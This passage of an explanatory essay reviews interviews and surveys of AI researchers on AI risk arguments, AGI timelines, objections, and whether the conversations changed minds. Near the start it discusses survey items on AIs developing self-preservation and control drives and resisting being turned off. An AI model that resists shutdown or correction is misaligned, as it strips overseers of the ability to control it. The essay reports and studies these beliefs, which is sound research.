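| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

Safety researchers and academics differed much more about the off switch than about self-preservation. There were too few safety researchers for the exact figures to mean much, but the large gap on the off switch suggests that the two groups disagree more about whether an AI's resistance would succeed than about whether it would resist. The self-preservation statement also differs slightly from Gates's argument, because "drives" that "spontaneously emerge" sound like the survival instinct that Gates deliberately left out.

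Only 21% of these experts said they knew the theory of instrumental convergence well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (Field's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, but the detailed results don't support that.) Half the sample nevertheless expected self-preservation drives, so people evidently reach the idea without knowing the term.

Researchers who knew more about instrumental convergence were somewhat less likely to think that people could always turn AI off (a correlation of -0.30) or that others overstate catastrophic risks (-0.23). The contrast was clearer for "scalable oversight", meaning methods of supervising AI systems that become more capable than people. Among those who knew that term well or fairly well, 15% thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

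Field suggests that some scepticism about AI safety may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. The correlations fit this, but they would look much the same if people who already worried about AI were more likely to read about it. Safety researchers could also produce part of the pattern, since their job requires knowing these terms, and Field recruited most of them through an AI safety fellowship. He tested the idea more directly by giving each participant one of four short texts. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary magazine article about AI. Opinions barely changed, whichever text people read. The texts took only a few minutes to read, but if unfamiliarity were the main obstacle, the warnings should have changed opinions more than the magazine article did.

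## The objection that the risk is far off, and whose views changed

### When interviewees expected AGI

Both arguments concern "highly intelligent systems", and in early 2022 no AI fully fitted that description. A researcher could accept both arguments and still think the danger was too distant to worry about. When Gates asked about the timing of AGI, they allowed that current methods might keep improving with more money and computing power, or might reach a limit and give way to a new paradigm.

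Of the 97 interviewees, 73 said at some point that AGI would happen. Among these, 32% gave a date within 50 years, 40% said 50 to 200 years, 18% said more than 200 years, and 28% gave a very wide range. The figures add up to more than 100% because some people gave several answers. The 32% is 23 people, so fewer than a quarter of all interviewees named a date before about 2072.

That was cautious even for the time. In the Stanford talk, Gates cited a 2016 survey of 352 researchers from the same two conferences. Their median estimate was a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by about 2061. This is a harder standard than the one Gates used in the interviews, because it includes physical work. Forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus expected a much weaker kind of general AI by 2030.

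None of the dozen or so researchers in NLP, the field that produced GPT-3, gave a date for AGI within 50 years, except perhaps as part of a very wide range. Researchers in computer vision were more likely than others to say that AGI would never come.

### The reasons for "never"

Thirty people said at some point that AGI would never happen, and 21 of them never said otherwise. The most common reason was that they could not see how current progress would lead to it. Others thought AGI would need a body, perhaps that of a robot that grew up in surroundings like a child's. Some thought researchers would first have to fully understand how the brain works, or that AGI would require a replacement for deep learning, the approach behind systems like GPT-3.

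These are mostly reasons for "not soon", since they are reasons to think something else has to happen first, without showing that it can't happen. Gates had already allowed for a new paradigm when asking the question, so anyone who said "never" because a new paradigm was needed must also have doubted that it would arrive.

Gates answered the doubts about deep learning by pointing to models that came out in April and May 2022, just after the interviews. One of them was DeepMind's Gato, a single network that could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. Gates granted that the future is hard to predict, but thought such results gave more reason to believe that scaling up deep learning would work. Gato also slightly weakens the objection about bodies, since it suggests that engineers can connect a general system to a robot if the system turns out to need a body.

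A belief that humans are special better supports the claim that true artificial intelligence will never arrive. Some interviewees held that something about human biology makes it impossible, or that machines cannot have human creativity. They found it strange to think that humans could make something smarter than themselves. Gates replied that evolution made humans, and that human engineers are in many ways more efficient than evolution.

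This is a good answer to the last point, because evolution had no intelligence and still produced people. It is less convincing to someone who thinks biology is essential, since everything intelligent that evolution has made is alive and has a body. It also doesn't establish a date, because evolution took billions of years and an engineer working a thousand times faster would still need millions.

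### The forecasts of 2026

The most common reason for saying "never" depended on how progress looked in February 2022, and it now looks much weaker. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the forecasting group AI Futures Project sharply shortened its estimates. Everyone who wrote the update now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow its development a great deal. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

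These forecasters, who also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, don't represent the whole field, and a random sample of conference authors might well give later dates. Their main evidence is an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one company, and that estimate could be wrong. Still, the AI Futures Project now thinks something similar to AGI may be about a year away, while more than half of the interviewees who expected AGI gave a date at least 50 years away.

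The philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argue that today's AI systems are generally intelligent "by reasonable standards". Their commentary in *Nature* is described in the Daily Nous post *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* Their argument makes "I can't see it from here" much harder to defend than it was in 2022. But an interviewee who said "never" would not have to change that answer, because Gates had asked about AI that could do the thinking in every current human job.

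### Does the date decide the two arguments?

Interviewees who expected AGI were more likely to accept the alignment argument (a correlation of 0.28 across 92 people) and the instrumental-incentives argument (0.27 across 89). A person can accept both arguments and still think AGI impossible, since they are about what such systems would do if they existed, but few people reasoned this way. Gates concluded in the companion post that expecting AGI is "approximately a prerequisite" for concern about AI risk. The wording of the arguments may contribute to this link, because both end with "this is dangerous", and people who think AGI will never exist have reason to reject that claim.

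The link is much weaker in the other direction, from expecting AGI to accepting the arguments. Seventy-three people expected AGI and only 55 accepted the alignment argument, so even if all 55 expected AGI, 16 others must have expected it, heard the argument and rejected it. For the instrumental incentives argument, the minimum is 12. Persuading a sceptic that AGI is coming removes one objection but leaves those about objectives, testing and oversight.

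Researchers who expected AGI sooner were not consistently more likely to accept the arguments. Those who expected it in under 50 years and those who expected it in over 200 were both more likely to accept the alignment argument than those in between, who were the most likely to accept the instrumental incentives argument. The groups are small and the pattern is probably noise, but it doesn't support the idea that researchers would accept the arguments if they expected AGI sooner. The shorter forecasts of 2026 may therefore have changed fewer minds about whether the arguments are right than about how urgent they are.

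### Other things to worry about first

Some interviewees questioned whether the problem deserved priority. Seventeen said that people using AI for bad ends was a bigger problem. Eleven said that AGI was less dangerous than other large-scale risks. Nuclear war was on people's minds during the invasion of Ukraine.

A person can hold either view and accept both of Gates's arguments, because someone who ranks one danger below another can still think both are real. Solving alignment might also make misuse worse, because an AI that does exactly what its user wants is more useful to a criminal than one that misunderstands.

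Gates thought risks from very general AI were neglected compared with risks from narrower systems, which matters for priorities because an extra researcher can usually do more in a field that has few. They also hoped that a well-aligned AGI could help bring nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change under control. That hope depends on somebody solving alignment first, so it doesn't address the concern of anyone who expects a nuclear war before then.

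Seven people said they would need to know what type of AGI developers were going to build before they could make it safe. Gates was "quite sympathetic" to a similar objection, that it is hard to predict far in advance how future systems will fail. Someone who worried about AI in the 1950s knew nothing about deep learning and could hardly have made progress. Gates said people should probably wait if AGI were 300 years and several paradigm shifts away, but thought it might come in 10, 20 or perhaps 40 years.

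Unlike the objection about misuse, this one is stronger or weaker depending on the date. If the AI Futures Project is even roughly right about timing, there is no time left to wait, and the systems to study are the language models that companies already sell. Someone who still expects a new paradigm can reply that safety work on language models may not apply to it. Gates partly shared that worry in 2022, when they thought most work on the risks of existing systems would not scale well to advanced ones.

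### Changes of mind during the interview

Nine of the 30 people who said AGI would never come also estimated when it would come. Four said more than 200 years, three said 50 to 200, and two said less than 50. Shermohammed and Gates checked four of the nine transcripts and found that "never" came first in each, which suggests that these people revised their view as they talked. But moving from "never" to "in more than 200 years" is a small revision with few practical consequences.

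In the later interviews, Gates also asked some interviewees directly whether they had changed their mind about anything. Of the 58 with an answer, 24 said yes, 22 said no and 12 were ambiguous. The 41% who said yes overstates the share for the whole sample, because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed very unlikely to have changed their minds, especially if they were frustrated with the interview. If none of the other 39 changed their mind, the share would be 25%.

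Even that would be a lot for a conversation of an hour or less with a stranger. But because the question asked about "anything", a researcher could truthfully have said yes after deciding that AGI was more likely than they had thought, that Gates's examples were weak, or that they should read more about the topic.

### Five months later

On 29 July 2022, Gates emailed the 86 people in the academic study, and 82 replied. Of those, 42 (51%) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had caused them to take a new action in their work. Only four people didn't reply, so the percentages would be almost the same even if the interview had affected none of them.

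One might expect the lasting effects mostly among people who had found the arguments convincing. The table compares those who accepted each argument with everyone else who replied to the email, including a few who had not answered the question about that argument.

| | People | Lasting effect on beliefs | New action at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted alignment argument | 47 | 45% | 19% |
| Everyone else | 35 | 60% | 9% |
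| Accepted instrumental-incentives argument | 46 | 54% | 11% |
| Everyone else | 36 | 47% | 19% |

People who had accepted the alignment argument were less likely than the rest to report a lasting effect, but more likely to report a new action. For instrumental incentives it was the other way round. These differences are probably due to chance. With groups of this size, a gap like the one between 45% and 60% would turn up about one time in six even if acceptance made no difference. People who accepted the alignment argument may have agreed with it already, leaving little for the interview to change, while the unconvinced may have found the discussion interesting, but that explanation should also apply to instrumental incentives, and it doesn't. Gates looked for a pattern and called the result "a wash".

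Reporting a change of mind in the interview was a much better predictor of reporting a lasting effect months later, with a correlation of 0.49 across 50 people (p = 0.0004, not corrected for multiple comparisons). Gates therefore recommends asking people whether they have changed their minds as a test of whether a conversation has had any effect.

The correlation shows some consistency in what people told Gates, but both answers are self-reports to the same friendly interviewer. Someone inclined to give a pleasing answer in March would probably do so again in July. The two questions also seem to measure different things, since seven of the 19 people who had said in the interview that they had not changed their minds later reported a lasting effect on their beliefs. They may have changed their minds after thinking about it further, or the interview may have made them surer of what they already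 believed.

The email did not include a question about which way anyone's beliefs had moved. Some of the 42 may have become more sceptical after hearing the best case for AI risk and finding it weak. It is also impossible to tell from the answers how much of the effect came from the arguments and how much from the person presenting them. In the comments accompanying *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates compared the interviews to therapy, where the relationship between two people affects how open they are, whatever the merits of the arguments. Gates thought being friendly and having a Stanford post had probably helped.

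Events outside the interviews could also have changed researchers' views. Gato and the other new models appeared between the conversations and the email, and a researcher whose views shifted because of them might have credited the interview. To account for this, Gates could have included a comparison group, interviewing some researchers about another subject and asking everyone the same questions about AI risk before and afterwards.

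### What would bring researchers into alignment work

Gates asked some interviewees whether they would work on alignment themselves. Of the 55 who answered, 13 were potentially interested and three already did such work. Almost all of the 13 said they would need to learn more, or would need a specific research question or some incentive.

Eleven of the 13 later answered the question about new actions at work, and none reported one. Among people who had turned alignment research down, a quarter reported a new action. At that rate, about three of the 11 would have done so, and the chance of none would be 4%. At the 15% rate among everyone who replied, the chance of none rises to about 18%, so the result may be due to chance. Still, it suggests that telling an interviewer "I'd be interested" is a poor sign of what someone will do. Gates was not convinced at the time that the interested people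 would act.

Interest in the research also had little to do with accepting the alignment argument. Among people who answered both questions, 31% of those who rejected the argument were interested, compared with 24% of those who accepted it. The latter figure rises to 32% if it includes people already doing the research. Gates suspected that interviewees had interpreted the question more practically, as asking whether they had enough freedom in their research to take on a related project. Some understood "alignment" to mean ethics in general.

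This fits what researchers said would get them to work on alignment. They wanted concrete technical problems close to their existing work, and most did not want to switch fields. Some complained that alignment researchers had not yet settled which questions to study. Others wanted to see the problem in current systems first, and tests since 2022 have gone a long way towards showing it. One person had tried working on long-term safety and found it depressing without a community of colleagues.

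In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, machine learning researchers rated several introductions to AI safety on how much they liked each one, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was. They tended to prefer the more technical and less philosophical material, another sign that researchers favor concrete arguments. Arguments about a hypothetical CEO are closer to the philosophical end, so Gates may have lost some support among people who would have listened to a result about a real model.

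Lukas Trötzmüller and Gates later turned the interviews into an interactive online guide. Each main chapter except one presents an argument and asks whether the reader agrees. Readers who disagree can choose among objections, most of which came from the interviews, then read a reply and say whether they find it plausible. Trötzmüller also drew on his own interviews with 22 members of the effective altruism movement, whom he picked because they were sceptical of AI risk or of work on AI safety.

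Both had doubts about the guide. Trötzmüller thought some of its arguments needed more rigour, and both worried that it might provoke resistance and do more harm than good, because readers can choose only from a short list of objections and then get a lot of text arguing against the one they picked. An interviewer can notice that someone is getting annoyed and change the subject, as Gates did when skipping questions, but a web page can't. Field's later experiment, in which short written warnings barely changed anyone's opinion, gives some reason to think the guide would do little good or harm.
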